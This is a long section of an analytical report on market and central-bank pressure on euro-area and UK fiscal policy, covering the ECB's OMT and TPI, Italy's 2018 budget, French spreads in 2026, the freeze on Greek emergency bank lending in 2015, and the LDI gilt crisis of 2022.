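The ECB never bought a bond under OMT, yet the Italian ten-year yield fell to about 4.5% by the end of 2012. Investors who believed that the bank would buy had no reason to sell first. The yield fell even though Italy's debt had not, which supports De Grauwe's argument that much of the earlier spread came from self-fulfilling fear.

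The conditions matter even when nobody uses the tools. Under OMT, a government had to ask for a rescue programme and sign a public agreement, which Italy and Spain were anxious to avoid. The TPI requires no signed agreement, and the ECB decides whether the rise in yields is "unwarranted" and whether the government's policies are sound enough. Its published criteria are only one input into that decision.

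That discretion gives the bank leverage. Italy had to refinance about €300 billion in 2012, and a yield two percentage points lower would have saved it about €6 billion a year. A government that hopes for such help has a reason to stay on good terms with the ECB before it needs any. If the bank published an exact trigger, governments could do the minimum to qualify and investors could bet on the threshold. But a vague promise may fail to calm investors when it is most needed. The leverage is limited because a collapse of Italy or France would damage the whole euro area, and governments know the ECB would find it very hard to refuse help.

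The August letter was more than a structural constraint, because two officials wrote down what they wanted. A government in the euro area may therefore face both an impersonal market and a central bank with identifiable preferences.

### Italy in 2018: an argument over 2.4%

Italy's election of March 2018 led to a coalition between the Five Star Movement, a populist party, and the right-wing League. A leaked draft of their agreement discussed procedures for leaving the euro. In late May, President Sergio Mattarella refused to appoint Paolo Savona, a Eurosceptic economist, as economy minister, and investors briefly expected a new election over euro membership. The ten-year spread reached nearly three percentage points on 29 May, up from about 1.3 early in the month. It narrowed when the coalition accepted another economist, Giovanni Tria, who said Italy would stay in the euro. The government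 had not yet adopted a budget, so investors were reacting mainly to the risk of exit.

The budget dispute began on 27 September, when the coalition set a deficit target of 2.4% of GDP for 2019. The previous government had planned 0.8%, and Tria had reportedly wanted about 1.6%. The extra borrowing would pay for a minimum income for poor households and earlier retirement for some workers. The target was below the EU's general limit of 3%, but the rules also required a country with as much debt as Italy to improve its underlying budget balance. The spread rose from about 2.4 percentage points to around 3.3 in mid-October.

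Within a week of the announcement, ministers lowered their deficit targets for 2020 and 2021, to 2.1% and 1.8%, but kept 2.4% for 2019. On 23 October the Commission rejected the budget plan, the first time it had rejected any member state's. Italy resubmitted it in November with the 2.4% target unchanged. The Commission then said a disciplinary procedure, which could end in fines, was justified. Around the same time, a new government bond for ordinary savers raised only a little over €2 billion, one of the weakest results for such a sale.

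In December the government cut the target to 2.04%, and the Commission dropped the threatened procedure. The spread ended the year at about 2.5 points. The cut in the target was less than a quarter of the planned increase in the deficit from 0.8% to 2.4%. But ministers had also lowered their growth forecast from 1.5% to 1%, which made any target harder to reach, so they had to find about €10 billion, or 0.6% of GDP. They kept both main policies and saved money partly by starting them later in the year.

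The timing suggests that investors and the Commission both influenced the government. It changed its targets for 2020 and 2021 soon after the sell-off and before the Commission's formal decision, although commissioners had already criticised the plan in public. It kept its 2019 target through the widest spreads of October and lowered it only when the disciplinary procedure was close. The government feared the procedure partly because of how investors might respond to it, so the two kinds of pressure reinforced each other.

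The ECB added to the pressure on Italy in 2018 by offering it no special help. OMT would have required a rescue programme that the coalition could hardly have accepted, and the bank was about to stop increasing its general bond holdings. At home, Tria and the prime minister, Giuseppe Conte, wanted a settlement, and the League's business supporters in the north disliked higher borrowing costs. The economy had also shrunk slightly in the third quarter, which made the original forecast hard to defend. This was a weak form of market discipline, because the government trimmed its policy under pressure from several directions but kept most of it.

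### France in 2026: a spread above Italy's

The French spread averaged 0.53 percentage points between 2022 and June 2024, when President Emmanuel Macron dissolved the National Assembly. The election that followed left no party or alliance with a majority. The spread jumped to 0.8 points after the dissolution and then rose in steps, following political events in France and abroad, according to *Quel est le coût pour les finances publiques du spread de taux*, a November 2026 note by Raul Sampognaro, an economist at the Paris research institute OFCE.

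The sell-off worsened sharply in autumn 2026, when Sébastien Lecornu's government was trying to pass a 2027 budget with large savings. By 6 October French borrowing costs were at their highest since 2002, according to Euronews' *France's sovereign debt crisis explained* (2026). On 22 October the spread reached 173.58 basis points, its widest since November 2011, and the ten-year yield briefly passed 5.14%. These figures come from a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *French debt risk premium reaches euro zone sovereign crisis levels* (2026), which attributes the move to doubts about the public finances, street protests, the difficulty of passing a budget and the presidential election due in 2027.

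*Haushaltssorgen treiben Risikoaufschlag französischer Anleihen auf 15-Jahreshoch* (2026), a German agency report, linked the wider French spread to both the strained budget and violent protests against the planned cuts. Proposing cuts may persuade investors that a government wants to repay its debt, but if the cuts cause unrest, investors may doubt that the government can carry them out.

So far the spread has cost France rather little. Sampognaro calculated what would happen if the market yields of 3 November, when the spread was 1.63 points, lasted until the end of 2027. The annual interest charge on the state's marketable debt would rise from €61.4 billion to €78.8 billion. It would still rise to €71.4 billion if France could borrow at German yields, because the state is adding to its debt and replacing old bonds that pay very little. The spread would therefore account for €7.4 billion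 of the charge, about 0.2% of GDP, rising to €13.2 billion by the end of 2028.

The average interest rate on this debt would be 2.52% at the end of 2027, still below the economy's potential growth rate in cash terms, which Sampognaro expects to be about 3.2%. The deficit, which he forecasts at 5.4% of GDP even if parliament passes the government's budget unchanged, is a much bigger reason for the debt ratio to rise. But if yields stayed high for a decade, the average rate would reach about 4.2%, and a government with debt of 100% of GDP would need a primary surplus of roughly 0.9% of GDP to keep the ratio steady.

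### Should the ECB buy French bonds?

The finance minister, Roland Lescure, said on 6 October that the turbulence was not yet severe enough to consider the ECB's emergency tool. He added that the government was reducing the deficit because it wanted to avoid that point at all costs. According to trend.at's *Frankreich derzeit kein Fall für ein EZB-Notprogramm* (2026), the ECB's chief economist, Philip Lane, told governments in the same period to budget for the interest rates they would actually face in the coming years.

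Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president and a former French finance minister, was blunter. *The ECB Does Not Want to Help France* (2026) reported on 14 October that she did not want to intervene and held France responsible. She had made clear that Paris must take the first steps, according to Euronews' *France's bond drama takes centre stage ahead of ECB rate decision* (2026). Unlike Trichet and Draghi in 2011, she said this in public and did not give the government a list of reforms. But refusing to help also puts pressure on a government, especially when everyone knows that the bank could reverse its decision.

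The economist Robin Brooks (2026) argues against ECB intervention in *The Debt Crisis in France*. He says French politicians neglected their deficit because they expected the ECB to rescue them. He blames the bank's help for Italy and Spain in 2022, when it used money from maturing German bonds to buy Italian and Spanish ones. He thinks a crisis there might have frightened France into acting. He would prefer to let euro governments default, as some American states have done.

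In August 2011 Italy's government softened its budget within weeks of the ECB's first purchases, which gives the incentive argument some support. The comparison with American states is weaker, because they owe much less than France relative to the size of their economies, and the federal government backs the banks. A French default would hit French banks and insurers directly, and the state that would normally rescue them would itself be in default.

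Defenders of intervention can point to Italy in 2012, where yields rose again even though Monti had done much of what the ECB asked. If a spread partly reflects how easily investors can switch between euro countries' bonds, no government can eliminate it through its budget alone. Cyrus de la Rubia, chief economist of Hamburg Commercial Bank, told the Austrian news agency APA that the ECB would probably use the TPI if the French crisis became acute, particularly if it spread to Italy, Spain and Portugal. Those governments could argue more easily than France that the rise in their yields was unwarranted.

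However, the euro's design does not explain why France has fared worse than other members. On 16 November the Italian ten-year yield was 4.41%, about half a percentage point below the French one, although Italy owes more relative to its GDP and has the same central bank. France was also paying less than the United States, which has its own currency and whose ten-year yield was 5.14% that day, according to ABC Bourse. Part of the difference reflects higher American inflation, and Brooks calculates that France's yield after inflation had overtaken America's by late October. On this evidence, the euro probably makes a French panic more dangerous, but French politics and deficits explain most of why the spread widened.

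That makes the TPI awkward to use. France has been in the EU's excessive deficit procedure since 2024, which does not disqualify it unless EU governments find that it has failed to act on their recommendations. But the ECB would also have to judge the rise in French yields unwarranted while its president was telling Paris to fix the cause.

Brooks (2026), in *How the ECB Will Help France*, expects the ECB to find a way round such rules. It could first let fewer of its French bonds run off, then stop shrinking its bond holdings, and finally invent another tool. He notes that unusually few of its French bonds ran off in September, but concedes that this could be noise. At the start of October he expected open intervention within weeks, but by the end of the month he thought spreads were still too narrow for the TPI.

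### The French budget in November and December

Investors, the ECB and the French government all wanted a smaller deficit, but parliament was the obstacle. In October, Journal du Net reported that the National Assembly had rejected the social security budget almost unanimously (*L'Assemblée nationale rejette massivement le budget de la Sécurité sociale*, 2026). On 4 November the Assembly rejected the revenue part of the state budget by 458 votes to none (Chauvin, *Rejet historique à l'Assemblée*, 2026). Deputies had by then changed the text so much that nobody would support it, and the Senate started again from the government's original version, according to Boursorama's *L'Assemblée rejette sèchement le budget de l'État, le texte envoyé au Sénat* (2026).

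The spread did not jump in response. It had peaked at 176 basis points in late October and mostly narrowed until 11 November, which suggests that investors had expected the defeat. It then widened slightly, to 156 points on 16 November.

On 24 November Lecornu asked senators for a compromise that would not increase the deficit. According to David's *Budget 2027 : les sénateurs étrillent la « lettre au Père Noël »* (2026), the right called this an impossible equation and the left wanted larger concessions, especially on tax. Five days later the Senate passed the revenue part by 194 votes to 119. Its right-wing majority had hoped to reduce the deficit to 5% of GDP, but it gave up plans to abolish several tax breaks for households. Senators had also voted to raise all pensions in line with inflation. Journal du Net's *Les sénateurs n'arrivent pas à atteindre l'objectif d'économies budgétaires*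 (2026) put the resulting deficit at 5.1%, higher than in the government's original text. The spread was still near its highest level for 15 years, but even politicians who favoured austerity preferred to protect pensioners.

On 2 December, Public Sénat's *Budget 2027 : Sébastien Lecornu prêt à avoir recours au 49.3* (2026) reported that Lecornu was ready to use article 49.3 of the constitution, under which a bill passes without a vote unless the Assembly brings down the government. He kept open the option of imposing the budget by ordinance as a last resort. The spread briefly touched a two-month low the next day, but the cause was an opinion poll showing a jump in support for David Lisnard, a pro-business presidential candidate, according to Euronews' *French bonds rally as David Lisnard gains in presidential polls* (2026).

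This was not a policy reversal. The government had proposed savings before the spread peaked and was still pursuing them in early December, while parliament was making them smaller. The pressure may have made Lecornu more resistant to a larger deficit, as Lescure's remarks in October suggest. But the extra interest was small enough for deputies to ignore, and many of them were more worried about voters than bondholders with a presidential election only months away.

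## Control of emergency lending to banks: Greece in 2015

A wide spread weakens a country's banks gradually, but a run on deposits can close them within days unless a central bank lends them the cash to pay out. In the first half of 2015, Greek banks stayed open only because of such loans, and the ECB could cap these loans. Two weeks after the ECB stopped the loans from growing, the left-wing Syriza government, elected that year to end austerity, agreed to a new austerity programme.

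### How emergency liquidity assistance works

Banks in the euro area normally borrow from the Eurosystem, which consists of the ECB and the members' national central banks. They must pledge collateral, assets that the lender keeps if the bank does not repay. A bank without enough acceptable collateral can ask its own national central bank for emergency liquidity assistance (ELA). The national central bank lends against weaker assets, charges a penalty rate and bears any loss itself, whereas the members share losses on ordinary Eurosystem loans.

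The Bank of Greece charged 1 to 1.5 percentage points more than the ECB's main rate for emergency loans, according to *Greece*, a Yale New Bagehot Project case study of the scheme. It accepted Greek government bonds whatever their credit rating, but lent less than they were worth, a reduction known as a haircut. With a haircut of 45%, bonds worth €100 support a loan of €55. The Greek government guaranteed the loans and also backed much of the collateral.

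The national central bank bears the risk of emergency liquidity assistance (ELA), but the ECB's Governing Council can restrict it. The Council, made up of the ECB's executive board and the national central bank governors, can do so if it finds, by two thirds of the votes cast, that the lending interferes with the Eurosystem's objectives and tasks. In 2015, 21 members could vote at any one time, so 14 votes were enough to restrict lending if everyone voted.

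For large sums, a national central bank usually asks the Council in advance not to object to lending up to a ceiling. If depositors keep withdrawing money, it has to ask repeatedly for a higher ceiling. The Council therefore came to decide regularly how much Greek banks could borrow, through its power to object.

ELA may go only to solvent banks, and it must not finance a government. The ECB's current *Agreement on emergency liquidity assistance* (2024) defines a bank as solvent if it meets the legal minimums for capital or has a credible prospect of meeting them within 24 weeks. The rules were looser in 2015. The Irish economist Karl Whelan argued in *The ECB and Financial Assistance Programmes* (2015), written for the European Parliament, that they left the Council enormous room for arbitrary decisions.

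### Why a cap closes banks

Suppose a bank has €70 billion of deposits and has already borrowed €20 billion of ELA. Its customers then ask for €5 billion.

| € billion | Before | After, if ELA can grow | After, if ELA is capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Government bonds | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Loans to households and firms | 78 | 78 | 78 |
| **Total assets** | **100** | **100** | **98** |
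| Deposits | 70 | 65 | 68 |
| ELA | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Capital | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If ELA can grow, the bank borrows another €5 billion and pays everyone. Under the cap, it pays out its €2 billion of cash and must refuse the other €3 billion, although its assets are still worth €10 billion more than its debts. It cannot demand early repayment of mortgages. If it had to sell loans at 70% of their value, raising €3 billion would cost it about €1.3 billion of capital, and raising about €23 billion would wipe out its capital, so a long enough run can make a solvent bank insolvent.

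Customers who know about the cap have a reason to withdraw before the cash runs out. Mason, in *Draghi Makes His Case*, cites De Grauwe's view that the ECB should have promised Greek banks all the cash they needed, because depositors who are sure of getting their money can leave it in the bank. Greek depositors also feared that Greece would leave the euro and convert their savings into a weaker currency. An unlimited promise would have reduced that fear too, since Greece was most likely to leave by running out of euros. But it could not have removed the fear while other governments were openly discussing Greek exit.

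### Who Greece owed

After a restructuring in 2012, most Greek government debt passed from private bond investors to official creditors, meaning other governments and public institutions, so private investors were not the main source of pressure in 2015. They had held more than 70% of the debt in 2010 and 2011, according to the Greek debt agency (PDMA, *Composition of Debt by Creditor*). In the restructuring, they had to give up about half the face value of their bonds (Vanham 2015, *How Greece's debt has shifted since the last bailout*).

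At the end of March 2015 Greece owed €312.7 billion, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima (2015). The euro area's rescue fund had lent €130.9 billion of this, individual member states €52.9 billion and the IMF €21.2 billion. The ECB and other euro-area central banks held €27.1 billion of Greek bonds. These debts made up about 74% of the total. Other bondholders held only €39.4 billion.

A government that has lent to Greece usually keeps the loan and negotiates, whereas a bond investor can sell. The official creditors could state their conditions and withhold the next loan until Greece met them. Because Greece was hardly selling any bonds, a rise in bond yields added almost nothing to its interest bill.

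Greece could still sell short-term Treasury bills, mostly to its own banks. But the ECB capped how many the banks could hold, because it considered lending to banks so they could lend to the state a way of financing the state. That left the government short of cash to repay its debts. World Economic Forum (2015) listed €1.6 billion due to the IMF by the end of June and €6.7 billion due in July and August on bonds held by the ECB.

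### From the election to the bank closure

Syriza won the election of 25 January 2015, and its leader, Alexis Tsipras, became prime minister in coalition with a small right-wing party. He had promised to reverse austerity and renegotiate the debt while keeping the euro. Greece was then in its second rescue programme. The European Commission, the ECB and the IMF, known as the Troika, negotiated the programme's conditions and checked whether Greece was meeting them.

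Depositors withdrew €13.3 billion from Greek banks in January 2015. On 4 February the ECB announced that it would stop accepting Greek government bonds as collateral for ordinary loans to banks. The bonds had been below the ECB's minimum credit rating for years, but it had waived that requirement because Greece was in a bailout programme. The ECB's *Eligibility of Greek bonds used as collateral in Eurosystem monetary policy operations* (2015) explained that it was not currently possible to assume the programme review would succeed. From 11 February, banks without other collateral had to rely on emergency liquidity assistance (ELA), which cost more and was subject to a ceiling set by the ECB's Governing Council.

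The ECB had tied its acceptance of Greek collateral to bailout programmes before Syriza took office. In December 2012, it restored the waiver after the Troika approved Greece's reforms. It had more choice over the timing of the withdrawal in February 2015, because the waiver would have lapsed on 28 February anyway. Transparency International EU (2017), which campaigns against corruption and for open government, reports that some observers took the early withdrawal as a "warning shot". The ECB's Governing Council was reportedly split fairly evenly over the decision.

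On 20 February Greece and the other euro members extended the programme to the end of June but could not agree on its conditions. Money kept leaving the banks, and the Council kept raising the ceiling on emergency lending, usually by small amounts. In late May the Council left the ceiling at €80.2 billion for a week, which Fortune (2015) called curious because withdrawals seemed to be growing. In mid-June the Council raised the ceiling to €83 billion. By then Greek banks had borrowed about €118 billion in total from the central banks, or 66% of Greek GDP, according to Draghi (2015) in *Hearing at the European Parliament’s Economic and Monetary Affairs Committee*.

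On 22 June the Greek government offered tax rises and pension savings worth about €8 billion over two years. The lenders wanted more spending cuts and fewer tax rises. Late on 26 June Tsipras called a referendum for 5 July on the lenders' latest terms and said he would oppose them. The next day, the other finance ministers refused to extend the programme beyond 30 June.

The Council met on Sunday 28 June and kept the ELA ceiling at Friday's level. The ECB's statement, *ELA to Greek banks maintained at its current level* (2015), mentioned both the referendum and the end of the programme. The ceiling was €88.9 billion and the banks had already borrowed about €87 billion, so they could borrow only about €2 billion more to cover the withdrawals expected on Monday.

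The government closed the banks that Monday and restricted payments abroad. Depositors could withdraw up to €60 a day from cash machines, though Central Banking's *Greek banks shut for a week as ECB freezes emergency fund* notes that foreign cards were exempt. On 30 June Greece failed to pay the IMF.

### The No vote and the July agreement

On 5 July, 61% of voters rejected the lenders' terms. The next day the Council left the ceiling unchanged but adjusted the haircuts on ELA collateral, according to the ECB's *ELA to Greek banks maintained* (2015). The haircut on Greek government debt became a uniform 45%. The Council did not order the banks to repay anything, but the change showed that it could also restrict their borrowing by lowering the value it assigned to their collateral. If a bank had borrowed the full €22 billion allowed against €40 billion of bonds at a 45% haircut, an increase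 to 55% would lower its limit to €18 billion and force it to find €4 billion at once.

The finance minister, Yanis Varoufakis, resigned the same day. He later told the New Statesman that he had wanted to respond to the bank closure by issuing government IOUs, writing down the bonds held by the ECB and taking control of the Bank of Greece. A small group of ministers had rejected this by four votes to two. The government might have been able to pay some wages and pensions with IOUs, but shops could have refused them or accepted them only at a discount, and the IOUs could easily have become a new currency.

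Tsipras instead asked for a third programme. At a summit that ended on the morning of 13 July, he accepted higher value-added tax, pension cuts, automatic spending cuts if the budget missed its targets, and a fund to privatise state assets. The German finance ministry had suggested a temporary exit from the euro as the alternative. Parliament passed the first measures on 15 July by 229 votes to 64. Many Syriza MPs voted against them, so Tsipras needed opposition votes.

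The next day the Council raised the ELA ceiling by €900 million. Finance ministers agreed to open talks on a three-year programme and to provide €7 billion of temporary loans, according to DW's *ECB raises Greece emergency credit*. The banks reopened on 20 July, with withdrawals limited to €420 a week.

### Did the ECB follow its rules?

The day after the freeze, Charles Wyplosz, an economist at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, argued in *Grexit* (Wyplosz 2015) that a central bank has to keep its banking system supplied with cash. He said that by refusing to do so, the ECB was pushing Greece out of the euro, which was a decision for elected politicians. He allowed that the law might have required the freeze, but thought that if it did, the euro area's design was deeply flawed.

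Wyplosz predicted that the banks would collapse and Greece would leave the euro. Neither happened, because Tsipras accepted the lenders' terms. Wyplosz may still have been right that the ECB had forced Greece to choose between those terms and leaving the euro.

He also dismissed the ECB's possible fear of losses, since any loss on ELA would fall on the Bank of Greece. This was true only while Greece stayed in the euro. When a Greek depositor moves €1 million to a German bank, the Bank of Greece owes that amount to the rest of the Eurosystem. If Greece had left, it might not have been able to pay, and the other members would have shared the loss.

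At a press conference on 16 July, Draghi denied that the ECB had caused the run or lent too little (Draghi and Constâncio, *Introductory statement to the press conference (with Q&A)*, 2015). In June, depositors withdrew €8.1 billion, while central bank lending to Greek banks rose by €10.3 billion. The Eurosystem's total exposure to Greece was about €130 billion, more than the €120 billion that households and firms still had in Greek banks. Draghi said some people had wanted the ECB to cut emergency lending to zero, which would have made the banks collapse immediately.

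A journalist asked Draghi how the ECB could refuse more loans to banks that its own supervisors considered solvent. He replied that the banks met the capital requirements then but that their future solvency was doubtful. Probably more than half of the largest banks' capital consisted of claims on the Greek state. If the state defaulted, those claims and much of the collateral would lose value. In a letter to two members of the European Parliament that September, Draghi (2015) gave the same reason for the decisions of 28 June and 6 July.

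The banks' reported capital supports the first half of his answer. In the World Economic Forum's *Why did Greece get more emergency liquidity assistance?*, four economists based in Germany put the main capital ratio of the four largest Greek banks at about 14% at the end of 2014, well above the minimum. They were defending the ECB against the opposite charge, that it was keeping insolvent banks alive. They argued that it had to keep lending while politicians were deciding on a rescue, because stopping would have made the decision for them. If the politicians refused, they thought, the banks would probably become insolvent and the lending would have to end.

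By 28 June the politicians had ended one programme without ruling out another, so a freeze was a defensible middle course, but it did not clearly follow from the rules. Under those rules, ELA should have stopped if the banks were insolvent, and the banks should have been able to borrow more if they were solvent and had spare collateral. Mason similarly objects that solvency and collateral must be judged for each bank, while the Council set one limit for the whole country. Draghi called the freeze proportionate, which is a reasonable description if the Council was exercising judgement, but not if the rules left it no choice.

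The ECB's defence and the critics' charge are largely compatible. The banks' solvency depended on the government's, which depended on a new rescue, which in turn depended on the government accepting the lenders' terms. A central banker applying the solvency rule in good faith would therefore have tightened lending when Greece rejected the terms and loosened it when Greece accepted them, and so would one who wanted to coerce Greece. We therefore cannot infer the Council's motive from the timing of its decisions.

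The freeze also worsened the finances on which the ECB based its judgement. The IMF's *Greece* (2015) said in July that the bank closures were adding significantly to the debt problem. It estimated that Greece would need €85 billion by the end of 2018 and called the debt "highly unsustainable".

Records of what the Council members knew and intended would help. The ECB asked outside lawyers for an opinion on its dealings with Greece over ELA, but refused to give it to Fabio De Masi, a member of the European Parliament, citing the confidentiality of legal advice. The refusal does not show that the opinion was unfavourable. Transparency International EU objected that, by that reasoning, the ECB could keep any delicate matter secret by sending it to outside lawyers.

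The ECB's membership of the Troika made its position harder to defend. On 15 June Draghi had said that elected politicians, not central bankers, must decide whether to lend Greece more money. Yet ECB officials were helping to negotiate the conditions for that money. Whelan recommended that the ECB stop designing or monitoring budget conditions and take over ELA itself, with the members sharing the risk. A second paper for the European Parliament, *The ECB’s Role in the Design and Implementation of Crisis Country Programs* (2015), concluded that the freeze's political associations had undermined the ECB's independence.

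### Ireland in 2010 and Cyprus in 2013

The ECB had been more explicit with Ireland. By the end of October 2010, Irish banks had borrowed €76 billion in ordinary Eurosystem loans and €33 billion of ELA, together equal to about two thirds of GDP. On 19 November, Trichet, then the ECB's president, wrote to the Irish finance minister, Brian Lenihan, making further support for the banks conditional on Ireland applying for a rescue. Lenihan replied two days later that Ireland would apply. The ECB kept the letter secret for four years.

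Whelan thinks that Trichet had already delivered the message by 12 November, and that the ECB determined the timing of Ireland's application for a rescue. He doubts that it determined whether Ireland would need one, because the banks' losses were enormous and investors had already lost confidence in the state. The ECB also insisted that two failed banks repay certain bondholders in full. The Irish economist Seamus Coffey estimated that this cost taxpayers about €4 billion, a small part of the total cost of the banking crisis.

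In Cyprus the ECB issued its ultimatum in public. On 19 March 2013 the Cypriot parliament rejected a levy on bank deposits, with no votes in favour. The levy was a condition of a rescue. Two days later the ECB announced that emergency liquidity assistance (ELA) would continue only until 25 March unless Cyprus had a programme that made its banks solvent. Early on 25 March Cyprus agreed to close its second-largest bank and impose heavy losses on large depositors.

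The ECB issued no such public ultimatum to Greece in 2015. It hardly needed to, because Greek ministers already knew from the Cyprus case that it was prepared to stop lending.

### Structural constraint or deliberate pressure?

The bank run itself was a structural constraint. Greek firms and households withdrew about €41 billion from November 2014 onwards, €32 billion of it by households, according to National Bank of Greece's *Pre-emptive actions by the household and business sectors limit the recessionary impact*. These households were protecting their savings and had no demands for Tsipras to meet, and many had probably voted for him.

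The ceiling on emergency lending was different because identifiable people voted on it and could have voted otherwise. The official lenders also set out their conditions in writing. Jérôme Roos's thesis, *Why not default?* (2016), treats Greece as a case of the structural power of finance. This report uses "structural" more narrowly, for constraints that work without anyone giving orders, and Greece received very detailed orders. Greece's structural position explains why those orders were so effective, since it could not create euros and no other lender would replace its existing lenders.

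Control of ELA mattered because it made default far more dangerous. Wyplosz pointed out that Greece's primary budget was close to balance, so taxes could cover roughly all spending except interest. If the banks had stayed open, the government could have stopped paying its official creditors and continued to negotiate for months. With the banks closed, businesses could not pay for imports, tax revenue was likely to fall, and waiting became very damaging.

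The freeze was only one of the reasons Tsipras gave way. He had made large concessions before it, and Greece did not have the money to pay the ECB about €3.5 billion due on 20 July. If Greece had missed that payment, the Council would have found it even harder to keep accepting Greek government debt as collateral. The freeze probably brought the decision forward by a few weeks and weakened Greece's position in the final talks.

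Greece gave up far more of its policy than Italy did in 2018, and the referendum is strong evidence that its government did not want to. The pressure came mainly from the conditions official lenders set, which a bank run made urgent, rather than from bond investors. Tsipras could still have chosen to leave the euro, but most Greeks told pollsters they did not want that. He called an early election in August 2015, after the new programme was agreed, and Syriza won it in September with 35% of the vote.

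## Forced selling by pension funds: the British mini-budget of 2022

When gilt prices collapsed in Britain in September 2022, many of the sellers were forced to sell, unlike the Greek depositors who chose to take their money out of the banks. Pension funds had bought gilts with borrowed money, and as prices fell they had to sell some to keep their debts within agreed limits. These sales pushed prices down further than investors' opinion of the Conservative government's tax cuts would have done alone. Liz Truss's government withdrew most of the cuts within four weeks, and many people concluded that investors had judged them reckless, though that explains only part of the fall in prices.

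### From the tax cuts to the resignation

Truss became prime minister on 6 September after promising Conservative Party members lower taxes. On Friday 23 September her chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year in what journalists called the mini-budget. He cancelled a planned rise in corporation tax, cut the basic rate of income tax from 20% to 19% and abolished the 45% top rate. The government intended to borrow to cover both the tax cuts and the cost of holding down energy bills, and raised its planned gilt sales for the financial year from £131.5 billion to £193.9 billion.

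Kwarteng published no OBR forecast, so investors had no official estimate of how his tax cuts would affect government debt. Beth Russell, a senior Treasury official, later told MPs she had warned him that borrowing for tax cuts this large could alarm the markets, according to City AM's *Kwarteng was warned by Treasury boffins about market reaction to mini-Budget*.

Gilt prices were already falling, because central banks in many countries were raising interest rates. The Bank of England had raised its own rate on 22 September and was preparing to sell some of its gilts. Long-term yields rose by about 20 basis points that day and by another 30 on the day of the mini-budget, when the pound fell by about 4% against the dollar. These figures come from a letter to Parliament by Cunliffe (2022), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability. The following Monday, the thirty-year yield rose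 by about 50 basis points. On Tuesday it fell by 20 in the morning, then rose by 67 before the evening. Until that week, the largest one-day rise since 2000 had been 29 basis points.

On Tuesday evening several managers told the Bank that their funds were about to run out of capital and would probably have to start winding up the next morning. Late on the morning of Wednesday 28 September, the Bank announced that it would buy long-dated gilts until 14 October, initially up to £5 billion a day. The thirty-year yield fell by more than 100 basis points that day. Much of the effect came from the announcement itself, since the Bank had bought only £3.7 billion of gilts by 5 October.

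The government began to retreat on 3 October, when Kwarteng agreed to keep the top rate of income tax. The day before, Truss had said she was committed to the whole package (Fortune, 2022). Yields then climbed again, especially on index-linked gilts, whose payments rise with inflation. The thirty-year index-linked yield rose by 63 basis points on 10 October, and the Bank began buying index-linked gilts the next day.

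On 14 October, the last day of the Bank's purchases, Truss dismissed Kwarteng, appointed Jeremy Hunt and let the rise in corporation tax go ahead. Donaldson and Ashton (2022) called it a humiliating reversal. On 17 October Hunt withdrew most of the remaining tax cuts, including the cut in the basic rate of income tax (*Chancellor Statement*, Hunt 2022). The measures abandoned since 3 October were worth about £32 billion a year, roughly 70% of the original total. Hunt kept a cut in the tax on house purchases and the abolition of a levy for health and social care. Truss announced her resignation on 20 October, six weeks after taking office.

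### How liability-driven investment works

Many British employers once promised their workers a fixed pension, and their pension schemes must make payments for decades to come. The cost of this promise depends on interest rates. To pay £100 in twenty years, a scheme needs about £46 today if it can earn 4% a year, but £55 if it can earn only 3%. A scheme can protect itself against falling rates by buying long-dated gilts, because their price also rises when yields fall. But if it puts all its money into gilts, it gives up the higher returns it hopes to earn on shares.

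Liability-driven investment (LDI) uses borrowing to get round this. Suppose a scheme owes pensions worth £300 million today and has £300 million of assets. It keeps £200 million in shares and other investments and puts £100 million into an LDI fund. The fund borrows £200 million and buys £300 million of gilts, three times its capital. If yields fall, the value of the gilts rises by about as much as the value of the pensions owed.

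The fund borrows mainly through repos, in which it sells gilts to a bank and agrees to buy them back later at a slightly higher price, so the gilts are in effect collateral for a loan. The table is based on the assumptions that the fund may not hold gilts worth more than three times its capital, and that a rise in yields of half a percentage point lowers the price of its gilts by 10%, which is roughly right for a twenty-year gilt.

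| £ million | At the start | After yields rise 0.5 points | After the fund sells £60 million of gilts | After yields rise another 0.25 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilts | 300 | 270 | 210 | 199.5 |
| Loans | 200 | 200 | 140 | 140 |
| Capital | 100 | 70 | 70 | 59.5 |
| Gilts divided by capital | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

At the start, the bank holds £200 million of gilts as collateral for its £200 million loan. When yields rise, those gilts fall in value to £180 million, so the bank asks for another £20 million of collateral. The fund can meet this call with gilts it has not pledged, but it now holds gilts worth 3.9 times its capital, which is above its own limit. It must either get £20 million of new capital from the pension scheme or sell £60 million of gilts and repay part of the loan.

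A fund with this limit therefore has to sell £2 of gilts for every £1 it loses. When many funds sell at once, they push yields up again. In the last column, their sales have raised yields by a quarter of a percentage point, which costs the fund another £10.5 million and forces it to sell £21 million more. The spiral dies out if each £2 of sales causes less than £1 of further losses across the funds, and accelerates if it causes more.

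The pension scheme is no worse off overall, because the value of the pensions it owes has also fallen by £30 million. It still has £200 million of other assets and could easily afford the £20 million. But its trustees have to approve the transfer and sell something to raise the cash, which can take longer than the fund has. The delay is worse in a pooled fund, where many small schemes invest together and each may wait for the others to pay first.

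### How much of the fall came from forced sales

The forced sales and the mini-budget hit gilts at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024), in *Fire sales of safe assets*, used records of almost every trade in gilts, repos and related derivatives. They compared gilts that matured at about the same time but that LDI funds had owned in different amounts at the start of September. News about the government's finances should affect such gilts almost equally, so if the ones that LDI funds owned heavily fell further, the funds' selling is the likely cause.

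Prices of the gilts that the funds owned heavily moved in line with those of other gilts before 23 September. By 27 September the heavily owned gilts had fallen 6.87% further. This gap disappeared when the Bank intervened, reopened to 7.77% by 11 October and was gone by the end of the month. If the funds had been selling because they knew something bad about those gilts, the gap should have lasted. A similar comparison for pooled funds alone gave a gap of 9.29%. A cruder comparison, between the third of gilts that LDI funds owned most heavily and the third they owned least, gave 16.7%. That is probably too high, because LDI funds preferred longer gilts, which react more to any news. Pinter and colleagues summarise the effect as a discount of about 10%.

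The average price of gilts with ten to thirty years to run fell by about 15% after the mini-budget. Pinter and colleagues divide 6.87% or 9.29% by this 15% to get 46% or 62%, or roughly half of the fall.

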